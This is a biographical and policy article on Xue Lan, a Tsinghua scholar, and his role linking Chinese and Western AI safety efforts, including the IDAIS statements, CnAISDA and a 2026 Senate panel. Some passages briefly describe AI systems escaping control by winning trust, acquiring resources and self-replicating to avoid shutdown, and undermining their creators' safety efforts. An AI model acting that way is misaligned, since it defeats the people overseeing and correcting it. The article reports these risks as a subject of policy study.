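# Xue Lan as a link between Chinese and Western AI safety communities

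## Xue Lan's standing in Chinese policy circles before 2023

Xue Lan (薛澜) is a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He advises the Chinese government on science and technology, and since 2023 he has signed several of the main international statements on the dangers of advanced AI. Western researchers, think tanks and journalists often treat him as a guide to Chinese thinking on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. His titles do not settle whether he speaks about AI risk for the Chinese government or as a professor with good access to it.

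The risks Xue is best known for discussing abroad are extreme risks, meaning very large-scale harm from AI. Such harm could come from misuse, such as biological or cyber attacks, or from loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Most of his career had little to do with either kind of risk.

### Career

Xue earned a bachelor's degree in optics and fine mechanics from Changchun in 1982, a master's from Stony Brook in New York in 1987, and a doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, according to *Corporate Governance*, a page on the website of SenseTime, an AI company whose board he sits on. He then taught at George Washington University and returned to China in 1996 to join Tsinghua. He was dean of its School of Public Policy and Management from 2008 to 2018, according to SCAI's *Lan XUE* (2025), a speaker's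 page from a Singapore government conference on AI. Since 2018 he has run Schwarzman College, a Tsinghua master's programme that draws about 80 percent of its students from outside China. He also heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which writes recommendations for Chinese policy and hosts international conferences.

Xue's research covers science and innovation policy, crisis management and global governance. He kept up his American ties as an adjunct professor at Carnegie Mellon and a non-resident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He therefore knew American universities and policy circles firsthand well before AI risk became a diplomatic subject, which helps explain why foreigners later found him easy to talk to.

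### How a professor's advice reaches the government

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) give the fullest English account of the people around Xue in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They describe Chinese academics as "main conduits for policy ideas" who supply technical knowledge and news of foreign practice, and often advise senior leaders of the Communist Party. Tsinghua is well placed for this role because it is China's leading university for science and engineering and has kept up foreign partnerships since its founding under American influence.

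The arrangement also limits what academics can do. University presidents are generally party officials, as Singer and colleagues point out, and research priorities stay in line with national goals. A Tsinghua professor can press the government to take a neglected risk seriously, but he would probably soon lose his access if he campaigned against a settled policy.

On 17 January 2014, Premier Li Keqiang invited Xue and other scholars and business people to Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound, to comment on the draft of his annual Government Work Report. Xue urged stronger social regulation, better market conditions for innovation, and pay reform in fields such as education and medicine, according to Tsinghua University's *Premier LI Keqiang Consulted with Dean XUE Lan on Government Work* (2014). The university did not report whether the premier changed the draft, and outsiders usually cannot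 tell what effect such meetings have.

Xue's most imposing title, listed in the Chinese biography in Schwarzman College's *薛 澜* (2022), is counsellor of the State Council (国务院参事), China's cabinet. A counsellor studies problems and offers opinions to the government, but has no vote in the cabinet and runs no ministry. "Consultant" or "advisor" would give English readers a better idea of the job. Both words are used for the provincial post in the machine translation in ReConnect China's *陕西省人民政府关于聘任兰建文为省政府参事的通知* (2025), a University of Vienna database entry on Shaanxi's appointment of a counsellor in November 2025.

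It is unclear whether he still holds the post. The World Economic Forum's undated profile, *Xue Lan*, lists it among his "public service appointments", but the Singapore organisers left it out in April 2025, as did Fudan University's July 2026 profile, *Xue Lan*. The organisers and Fudan both mention another role with "State Council" in its name, convener of a panel on public administration. That panel belongs to the cabinet's committee on academic degrees and deals with university disciplines, not AI policy.

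None of this makes him an official, although some Americans described him as one in 2026. An official holds a post in the state or party hierarchy and can sign a regulation or negotiate for the government, while an adviser offers opinions that the government is free to ignore. Chinese organisers observe the difference. In March 2026, Xue and Li Meng sat on the same panel at a forum hosted by the State Council's research centre. *人工智能治理* (2026), the record of the session by the host foundation, 中国发展研究基金会, lists Li as a former vice minister of science and technology and Xue as a dean and professor.

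Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1, talks between officials and outside experts Track 1.5, and talks among outside experts alone Track 2. Xue's posts qualify him for Track 2 and Track 1.5, but not to speak for China in Track 1.

### The expert committee and its two texts

Xue's formal role in AI policy began in 2017, the year the State Council issued a national plan for AI development. That November he became one of two professors on a new advisory committee on AI strategy. A member from industry said its job was to advise the government on strategy, above all on building up the AI industry. The committee seems to have met rarely. *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found Chinese press reports of only one later event that the whole committee attended.

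Xue's reputation owes more to the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (the expert committee), which the Ministry of Science and Technology set up in early 2019 with him as chair. Xue described its task as researching policy recommendations and finding areas for international cooperation. New America's *Translation* (2019) lists the seven original members. Five came from universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, including the AI researcher Zeng Yi, and two came from companies, the online retailer JD.com and the facial-recognition firm Megvii. None was a ministry official. The committee could draft and recommend, but it had no power to make law, license products or fine companies.

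Even Chinese state media blurred the line between the committee and the government. Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, called the committee "the AI branch of the Chinese government". A foreign reader could understandably have taken Xue for an official on that basis.

The eight principles appeared on 17 June 2019. Most cover matters common to AI ethics codes worldwide, such as fairness, privacy and shared responsibility, but two bear on the later debate about extreme risk. One calls for AI to be "secure/safe and controllable", with systems that people can audit, supervise and trace. The other, headed "agile governance", calls for continued research into the risks of increasingly advanced AI, but also for regulators to respect the way the technology develops. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), Stanford University's copy of the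 same English text, uses "secure/safe" because the Chinese word 安全 covers both security and safety. This ambiguity recurs throughout Chinese AI policy, and only context shows whether a text that demands 安全 is about political content, hacking or a system that escapes control.

Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕* (2019) reported that Li Meng, then a vice minister at the ministry, cited the committee and its principles at a Beijing conference in October 2019 as evidence of China's basic attitude to responsible AI. The principles thus gave the government a national position to present at home and abroad, while the document carried the experts' names and did not commit any ministry to anything.

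Xue also used his position as chair to point out gaps. At the July 2020 World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai with central government backing, he said that rules on the ownership and use of data "are still to be improved", according to *Data privacy concerns weigh heavily on China's AI leadership ambitions*, a South China Morning Post report by Hu and Xue. Saying that the rules are incomplete and that the government should finish them is fairly typical of what a Chinese adviser can say in public.

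On 25 September 2021 the committee published a longer text, the "Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence". Its six basic and 18 specific requirements apply to people and institutions that manage, develop, supply or use AI. The requirement on controllability gives people the right to refuse an AI service, withdraw from it at any time and shut the system down. The next sentence, "Ensure that AI is always under human control", is the one Western readers quote most.

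According to Singer and colleagues, some Chinese technical experts had worried about catastrophic AI risk since the late 2010s, and the norms were the first significant sign of that worry in policy. That may be right, but the text around the control clause deals with more ordinary concerns. The committee said that it had considered public concern about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness in drafting the norms. The control clause follows directly from a user's right to switch a service off, and the same article warns people neither to underestimate nor to exaggerate ethical risks. The clause gave later advocates an official-looking Chinese phrase to build on, but it set no test for whether a system is under control and made nobody responsible for checking.

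Neither the 2019 principles nor the 2021 norms had legal force of their own. AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, classes the principles as "aspirational", though it also attributes them to the central government. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) notes that the norms contain no penalties or method of enforcement. China did write binding AI rules in these years, on recommendation algorithms in 2021 and on deepfakes in 2022, but Singer and colleagues judge that the priority then was control over online content. The later draft measures in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) cite the national law on scientific and technological progress as their basis, whereas the committee's norms cited a development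 plan and the committee's own earlier principles.

### Whether he still chairs the committee

Singer and colleagues wrote in a June 2025 Carnegie paper that Xue "was" the committee's chair, while American media in 2026 called him its chairman. The Chinese evidence suggests that he still holds the post. Fudan University listed him as the committee's director in July 2026. In August, *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), published in the Chinese policy newsletter Pekingnology, introduced him as the committee's current chair above a translated speech that he had reviewed himself. The "was" in the Carnegie paper is also weaker evidence of a departure than it looks, because it occurs in a passage about the 2021 norms. The same paper uses the present tense for Zeng Yi's membership of the committee.

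The title now counts for less in China, and foreign writers make more of it than Chinese editors do. He very probably still holds the chair, but three Chinese outlets that interviewed him in 2026 introduced him by his Tsinghua posts: 人民日报 (the People's Daily, the party's newspaper) in *推动完善人工智能全球治理* (2026), 看看新闻Knews (Shanghai television) in *锚点｜世界人工智能大会，将给世界带来什么？* (2026), and 21世纪经济报道 (the 21st Century Business Herald) in *专访薛澜* (2026). The Shanghai broadcaster also mentioned his connection with China's AI ethics norms and governance principles, work from 2019 and 2021.

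### Company boards

Company filings show that Xue is a paid director of SenseTime, a Hong Kong-listed company that builds large AI models. He joined the board as an independent non-executive director on 7 December 2021, about three weeks before the shares began trading. SenseTime's *Annual Report 2025* lists him as chair of the nomination and corporate governance committees and records that he attended all eight board meetings that year. His fee for 2024 was 1.278 million yuan, or roughly $180,000, according to the page *SenseTime Group Inc. 商湯集團股份有限公司* on Webb-site, a database of Hong Kong company filings.

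Besides his seat on SenseTime's board, Xue has one at the computer maker Lenovo. Pandaily's *HTC Chairwoman Cher Wang Added to Lenovo's Board Of Directors* (2022) reported his appointment in June 2022, and Lenovo (2026) still listed him in June 2026. He also joined the board of the software company Neusoft in May 2020 but may since have left. The biographies from Schwarzman College, Fudan and the Singapore conference mention none of these companies.

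For SenseTime's independent directors, including Xue, "independent" means only that their judgement is free of the company's management. SenseTime checks their independence each year under Hong Kong's listing rules and gives them no share awards. These safeguards protect shareholders, but they do not cover directors who, like Xue, also advise the state on rules for the company's industry. The ministry evidently saw no problem with closeness to industry, since the expert committee included company people from the start.

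The filings contain no sign that SenseTime influences what he says in public, and the conflict of interest matters more for some of his views than for others. Strict controls on advanced models would cost a company like SenseTime money, so his warnings about extreme risk run against its commercial interest. His preference for flexible, "agile" regulation suits the company, so readers have more reason to be cautious about that view. However, his committee adopted that phrase in June 2019, before he joined any of the three boards.

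### Three senses of influence

Singer and colleagues count Xue among China's "policy entrepreneurs", people who work to get an idea adopted as policy but cannot adopt it themselves. Whether such a person has influence depends on what "influence" means, and writers on Xue often switch between meanings.

Xue's influence can take three forms. He can be heard abroad, as shown by invitations, quotations and signatures, for instance on the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), meetings since 2023 at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint texts. He can carry ideas into Chinese institutions, so that a concern common among foreign researchers appears in a Chinese committee text or gets its own Chinese organisation. The obvious later example is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart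 to foreign AI safety institutes (AISIs), government-backed bodies such as the UK's that study and test the risks of advanced AI. He can also change government decisions, but this is much harder to show. The evidence would have to be a rule, a budget or a negotiating position that came out differently because of him.

By the end of 2022, people abroad listened to Xue as an expert on Chinese science policy, but hardly yet on extreme risk. He had had modest success in bringing ideas into institutions, since a ministry's expert body had published a sentence about human control while he chaired it. There is no public evidence from these years that he changed a government decision on AI. The premier's forum in 2014 shows that he could reach the top of the government, and the two committee texts show that the ministry would let his group write in its name as long as the texts were not binding.

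## Joint statements and a Chinese safety body, 2023 to 2025

Xue took up extreme risk when so few people were discussing it between China and the West that one well-connected professor could stand out. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024), Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, counted eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. Only two focused on frontier safety. Most participants were foreign policy and military experts, with fewer scientists or people from industry. The range of subjects was only starting to widen. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, launched a forum on AI and biology in April 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025).

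### How ChatGPT changed the subject

Xue described the shift himself in a keynote at a Chinese digital economy conference on 1 April 2024. Geopolitechs (2024), a site on Chinese technology policy, translated the speech into English. He asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most mental tasks, could one day become uncontrollable and threaten the survival of human society. He recalled that in 2020 some technologists had thought it too early to discuss governing AI, and "we weren't as concerned" about AGI. He said ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had since persuaded many experts that AGI might arrive much sooner.

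That recollection is a further reason to doubt that his committee had catastrophe in mind when it wrote about human control in 2021.

The question about survival also took up little of the speech, and Xue spent more time on the weaknesses of China's AI industry. He said China had more than 130 large language models, but many were thin wrappers around foreign open-source ones. He also said American export bans had "choked" the supply of computing power and the technical gap with the United States had widened. He presented loss of control to his Chinese audience as one of many problems, and he also wanted China to catch up.

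### The joint statements

Xue's best-known signatures are on the IDAIS statements. Four scientists convened the first dialogue in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from corporate AI labs, supports the series.

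IDAIS lists Xue as a signatory of the Beijing and Venice statements but not of the Oxford one. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter about that year's WAIC, reports that he also signed the Shanghai statement.

| Meeting | What the signatories asked for | Did Xue sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance | No |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction | Yes |
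| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, and money for research on safety and verification | Yes |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety checks before and after release, red lines that outsiders can verify, and AI that is safe by design | Yes |
| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Unconfirmed |

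The Beijing meeting included people with more direct power over AI than professors have. Zhang Peng, founder of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, both signed the red lines. On the second day, the scientists took their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. IDAIS reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but it did not name them or report any commitments from them.

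In May 2024 Xue, Bengio, Yao and others published "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress" in the journal *Science*. The paper warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems", a phrase Singer and colleagues quote. In announcing the paper, the University of Oxford explained that AI systems could escape control by winning people's trust, acquiring resources, and copying themselves across server networks to avoid being stopped. Philip Torr, an Oxford engineer and co-author, stressed its recommendations on what companies and governments should commit to. Xue had told his April audience that the paper's central demand was global governance of AI.

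Xue's most distinctive contribution was as lead drafter of a working report by several Chinese institutions on AI safety as a "global public good". Singer and colleagues date the report to 5 July 2024, the day after WAIC opened. Economists use "public good" for something that benefits everyone no matter who pays for it, so each country is tempted to leave the cost to others. Applied to AI, the term implies that a country that finds a safety technique should share it with its rivals.

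Two months later the Venice signatories centred their statement on the same phrase. Xue may have helped to bring it there, but the idea did not start with him. In October 2023 Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, had published the Chinese text of the Oxford statement, which called AI safety a common interest of the whole world that deserved public and private investment (Tsinghua AIR, 2023). Ideas evidently moved in both directions between the Chinese and Western members of this group.

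Premier Li Qiang used a similar phrase at WAIC in July 2025. According to Concordia AI, he said AI should be an international public good and linked this to helping poorer countries build up their own AI. Li was talking about access to the technology, whereas Xue's report was about protection from it. The two positions are compatible, but a foreign reader who confuses them will overestimate how far the government had adopted Xue's concern.

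Xue also co-wrote the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from the Singapore government's AI conference in April 2025. Its contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Tsinghua and METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. It contains fewer demands on governments than the IDAIS statements because it deals with what researchers should study. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updates the list, with separate sections on testing AI systems, building them to be trustworthy, and assessing the risk of losing control of them.

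The statement from the Shanghai dialogue of July 2025 was more urgent than earlier IDAIS texts, which, as Concordia AI observed, had mostly placed the danger in the future. Xue and the other signatories wrote that some systems already showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety efforts. They again presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, also signed, so the most detailed English account of these meetings comes from an organisation that took part in them.

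It is uncertain whether Xue stayed with the series in 2026. In their text, Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao, the institute's dean, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) names Zhang, its own dean, but neither names Xue. The London signatories expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted governments to require pre-release testing by "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", a firmer demand than anything in the three statements Xue is known to have signed.

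Xue's known ties to Oxford consist of jointly signed statements, the *Science* paper and a workshop. Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, signed the same Beijing and Venice statements as Xue and attended the Shanghai dialogue with him. In July 2025 Trager's initiative, the Oxford China Policy Lab, Xue's institute and three other organisations hosted a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. The hosts barred participants from attributing what others said, so outsiders cannot tell what Xue contributed.

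### How Western analysts placed him

In August 2024 Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in the title of an article that Chinese views on AI safety were "changing—quickly". Two months later Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest published a survey of Chinese bodies that might serve as counterparts to the foreign safety institutes. They and Scott Singer then wrote the June 2025 Carnegie paper, which features Xue more prominently than any other work by Western analysts.

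Singer and colleagues name Xue as one of four notable figures involved in building CnAISDA, along with Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and the AI researcher Zeng Yi. They call him "an important external adviser to the powerful State Council" and believe that experts in this group "appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic AI risks". The statements Xue signed support their view that he is concerned, but his State Council post may have ended by then.

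AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), a commentary from later that year, describes Xue in almost the same way, as "a key adviser to China's powerful State Council". The same three people wrote both pieces, so the two count as only one source for the description.

### From Bletchley to Paris

The idea of a Chinese safety institute grew out of the summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Britain had invited China despite strong criticism, and China signed the summit's declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States also announced the first two AI safety institutes there. Some leading Chinese experts wanted China to have one too, partly because the new institutes were becoming the places where countries discussed frontier risk.

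Nothing public happened until June 2024, when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed lab. Several Chinese panellists welcomed it. In July the Communist Party's Central Committee called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". The party did not specify which risks it meant, and its official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. Supporters of a national institute could still cite this as high-level backing.

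Several groups then competed for the role of China's AI safety institute (AISI). The Shanghai and Beijing governments each set up a local safety lab, and websites for a purported Chinese AISI appeared. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June and showed the United Nations a slide about a similar body in September. At the end of the year China still had no national institute.

CnAISDA launched in February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue's institute hosted the event jointly with the Shanghai Qizhi Institute, which Yao heads. Xue introduced CnAISDA as a network of China's leading resources in AI development and safety and as China's counterpart to the AISIs abroad, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The eight founding members included Tsinghua and Peking University, state-backed labs in Beijing and Shanghai, and two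 think tanks close to the government. The network listed a Tsinghua address and telephone number.

Xue's part in the launch is well documented, unlike his part in the negotiations before it. Singer and colleagues name him as one of the network's builders, but in their account of 2024, Zeng Yi is the individual who acts publicly. Fu Ying then became the network's main spokesperson. A network also suited the government, which did not have to choose among the competing institutions.

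### Carnegie's argument about how ideas spread

Singer and colleagues conclude from this history that ideas about AI safety can take hold in a country with a different political system without a treaty, as long as they serve that country's interests. In their account, experts pick up an idea at foreign meetings, put it in terms their government can accept, and establish it in a Chinese institution. Their paper draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

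In May 2024, AI developers at a summit in Seoul promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would trigger safety measures. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese signatory at first. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a domestic set of safety commitments. These cover similar ground but put less emphasis on defining the thresholds.

CnAISDA's founding document provides further evidence and a more direct link to Xue. The Venice statement, reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, called on experts to "build further scientific consensus on risks and red lines". Five months later, the founding document handed out in Paris proposed to "establish scientific consensus in terms of risks and red lines" and to set early warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. Xue, Yao, Fu and Zeng had all signed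 the Venice statement and could have carried its wording into the later document.

The Chinese version of the Paris document is slightly weaker, because it mentions early warning but leaves out thresholds. In the network's name, "safety" comes before "development" in English and after it in Chinese, which may reflect what each audience wanted to hear.

Evidence that the group influenced China's leaders is much weaker. Singer and colleagues suggest that the CnAISDA group "may be influencing" top leaders' thinking. They cite a Politburo study session in April 2025 at which President Xi Jinping spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI and called for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. However, the expert who briefed the Politburo that month was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, whom AI Frontiers does not list among CnAISDA's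 leaders. Zheng told WAIC in July that AI in charge of its own training could escape human control, so the leadership had at least one other adviser with similar worries.

The order of events also makes it harder to argue that Xue directly influenced government policy. Premier Li spoke at Davos in January 2024 about red lines that AI must not cross, two months before Xue and the other IDAIS signatories proposed theirs in Beijing. China's revised national emergency plan listed AI safety among the risks to monitor in February 2025, two weeks after the Paris launch, but such a plan takes longer than that to prepare. Xue and his colleagues may have helped make such language acceptable, but the Carnegie paper does not tie any particular government decision to him.

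According to Singer and colleagues, CnAISDA seemed to have no budget or staff of its own, while Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's website existed only in English, and it did not test AI models, although some of its members did. They thought the Chinese government had probably backed it mainly to secure a place in international discussions, which requires sending credible people abroad but does not require new rules for Chinese developers.

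### The first test in Shanghai

Before WAIC opened in July 2025, Singer and colleagues proposed it as an early test of CnAISDA's influence, based on whether top leaders would engage seriously with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow.

The network organised a three-hour plenary on development and safety, the first of WAIC's main sessions to focus explicitly on AI safety. Xue took part with Yao, Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, said that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". No official had publicly confirmed this before. Huo did not say what the support consisted of.

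Premier Li also told the conference that humans should always control AI. Concordia AI found his message very similar to the one he gave a year earlier. The organisers released an action plan that included shared safety testing and emergency response, but they issued it in the conference's name and identified no government body to carry it out.

The most concrete result was a new version of the company safety commitments. The original six included commitments on safety teams, testing and data security. The revision broadened the frontier-risk commitment to include misuse in high-risk settings, but didn't define those risks. It also dropped that commitment's mention of AI agents. A seventh commitment, to take part in international dialogue on safety, was closest to CnAISDA's own purpose.

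Two other bodies deserve most of the credit for the commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry group guided by the industry ministry, launched them in December 2024. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the same ministry and a founding member of CnAISDA, asked companies to report on how they were carrying them out. CnAISDA gave the new version a venue and an international audience. Xue deserves some credit for that as one of the network's leaders, but neither Concordia AI nor AI Frontiers credits him with drafting the commitments or recruiting the companies.

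It is also unclear how many companies endorsed the new text. Concordia AI reported that five had joined the original 17, including the phone maker Honor and the telecoms company ZTE. AI Frontiers found that DeepSeek and other important companies were missing from the second round. The two may have counted differently, since a company could remain on the original list without endorsing the revision. The think tank had collected 43 examples of how signatories were meeting the commitments, but these were too general to show what any one company did.

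A commentary in AI Frontiers called CnAISDA "an all-star team, with limited resources" and concluded that it had so far done little of substance about global-scale risks. The same people wrote the Carnegie paper, so the commentary shows that WAIC had not changed their minds, but it is not a second opinion. The most substantial technical work at the conference came from one of the network's members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory. With Concordia AI, it published a framework for managing severe risks and an evaluation of 18 leading models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. The laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, a software tool made by Britain's AISI.

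## The Capitol Hill panel of April 2026 and the dispute over whom he represents

By 2026 Xue was becoming known outside specialist circles. TIME magazine included him in *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025*. According to Fox News, TIME credited him with helping establish a national AI safety body, evidently CnAISDA, to "bridge" the gap between technical experts and policymakers. Fox called the body "CCP-backed", referring to the Chinese Communist Party, but quoted only the word "bridge" from TIME.

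Xue may also have backed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded by Max Tegmark. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, along with strong public support. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Zeng Yi said in April 2026 that he, Tegmark and Xue had all backed the statement. Xue took part in the same discussion but did not mention the statement. If Zeng was right, Xue has supported a much stricter demand than those in the IDAIS statements he is known to have signed.

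### The panel

Zeng made the remark at a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont held at the US Capitol on the evening of 29 April 2026. A month earlier, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed halting the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed broader rules. His guests were Tegmark, a physicist at MIT; David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal; and Xue and Zeng, who joined by video at 7 a.m. Chinese time on 30 April. The livestreamed discussion lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reported that most of the audience in the room were congressional staff and progressive activists.

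Zeng, not Xue, answered the questions about extinction and loss of control. He said nobody yet had scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe, or a practical method for doing it. He added that people could lose control by handing decisions to AI, or by failing to notice when they needed to step in.

Broadband Breakfast reported that all four panellists thought prominent warnings of extinction were not overstated, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. However, Xue gives no such answer in the remarks collected in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Sanders asked Zeng by name about loss of control and asked Xue about governance, so this does not show that Xue was avoiding the subject.

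Xue's Institute for AI International Governance wrote in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) that all four speakers agreed that uncontrollable AI was a plausible outcome and that current assessments might underestimate the risk. Xue heads the institute, so he presumably accepts this summary, which also fits the statements he had signed before.

### What Xue told Sanders

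The institute also published its own text of Xue's answers, *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). It differs in places from Pekingnology's transcript. In the institute's text, for example, Xue says people must learn to "embrace" the changes AI brings, while the transcript has "cope with".

Sanders first asked whether the world had come together to address the threat from AI, as it had with nuclear war and pandemics. Xue said countries had been trying, but "not enough and not very effective". He mentioned the AI summits that began in Britain in 2023, a United Nations scientific panel, a UN dialogue planned for July, and various regional and bilateral efforts. He called these efforts fragmented and gave three reasons why they fell short:

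- People may not see AI's risks coming or understand how the systems behave.
- The technology changes much faster than the rules, which he called the "pacing problem".
- Geopolitical tensions make it hard for the main AI countries to design guardrails together.

When asked what China was doing, Xue said it tried to balance innovation and safety through "agile" and "adaptive" governance. He used "agile" to mean that regulators should act quickly, accept some gaps and fix them later. He said government and companies should stop playing "cat and mouse" and work on risks together, and that regulators should avoid heavy punishment "when nudge may work", unless there is clear danger to the public interest. Pekingnology's transcript has "when it may not work", which changes a preference for mild measures into a doubt about whether punishment is effective.

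He used "adaptive" to mean learning by doing. China began with general principles, then passed laws on personal information, data security and cybersecurity, and later added rules for particular technologies, such as its interim measures on generative AI. He also cited the safety commitments that Chinese companies updated at WAIC in 2025. In Pekingnology's transcript, he says "we organized" the companies, but the institute's text doesn't include an organiser. He may have been claiming some credit for CnAISDA, though "we" could refer to many people.

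Xue said this system "still has weaknesses and problems" but had supported China's AI development "in a balanced way". He did not specify the weaknesses. In a later exchange about children, which only Pekingnology includes, he said that China needed to keep updating its rules on online information and that governance was always playing catch-up. This is a real admission, though every government has the same problem.

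In his last main question, Sanders quoted a lecture in which Xue had called geopolitical rivalry "the big elephant in the room". Xue replied that people should first drop the "inaccurate narrative" of an AI race between the United States and China. He said that companies from other countries might overtake today's leaders, and that the real contest was among companies worldwide to offer better models at less risk to society.

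This was his weakest answer. Governments restrict chip exports and support their own companies, and they care which country leads. Xue had compared the two countries in his April 2024 speech in China, when he complained about American export bans. In Washington, he acknowledged the rivalry but treated it mainly as an obstacle to cooperation.

His argument for cooperation was stronger because it did not require the rivalry to end. "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe," he said, and he proposed joint work on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reported that he called such areas "safe zones". He also wanted the two countries to help the rest of the world gain access to AI, saying it would be "frightening" if only a few countries and companies had the most powerful tools.

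### The American reaction

Much of the criticism came before the panel, so it concerned the guest list rather than anything Xue said there. On 27 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Senator Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Newsquawk's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent criticises Senator Sanders over AI regulations* (2026). He said the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard".

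Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but thought them overstated. He objected to discussing them with "foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party". Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, pointed to Tsinghua's ties to the party. He noted that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus, and said Sanders wanted to give China a seat at the table while China shut American companies out. Rick Crawford, chair of the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a threat to national security, according to Particle News' *House Intel Chair Calls Sanders a National Security Threat Over AI Panel*, a short summary of a television interview.

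News outlets described the two Chinese guests differently. Fox News called them "officials", as did a later commentary in Townhall (2026). The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers* called them "CCP-backed academics". Some reports also got basic facts wrong. Fox repeatedly used the men's given names as surnames, and Broadband Breakfast wrote that Xue had briefed the UN Security Council, probably confusing him with Zeng, who told the panel he had.

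The Washington Post's editorial board addressed the discussion itself in "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". As quoted by Pekingnology, the editorial called Xue and Zeng "academics" who "made the case for involving the United Nations to create guardrails". That somewhat overstates what Xue said, since he mentioned the UN's work only as an example of efforts that were falling short.

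Sanders had already answered the complaint about inviting Chinese scientists. He told reporters that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, leading American and Chinese scientists could do the same, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Trump was due to visit Beijing in May.

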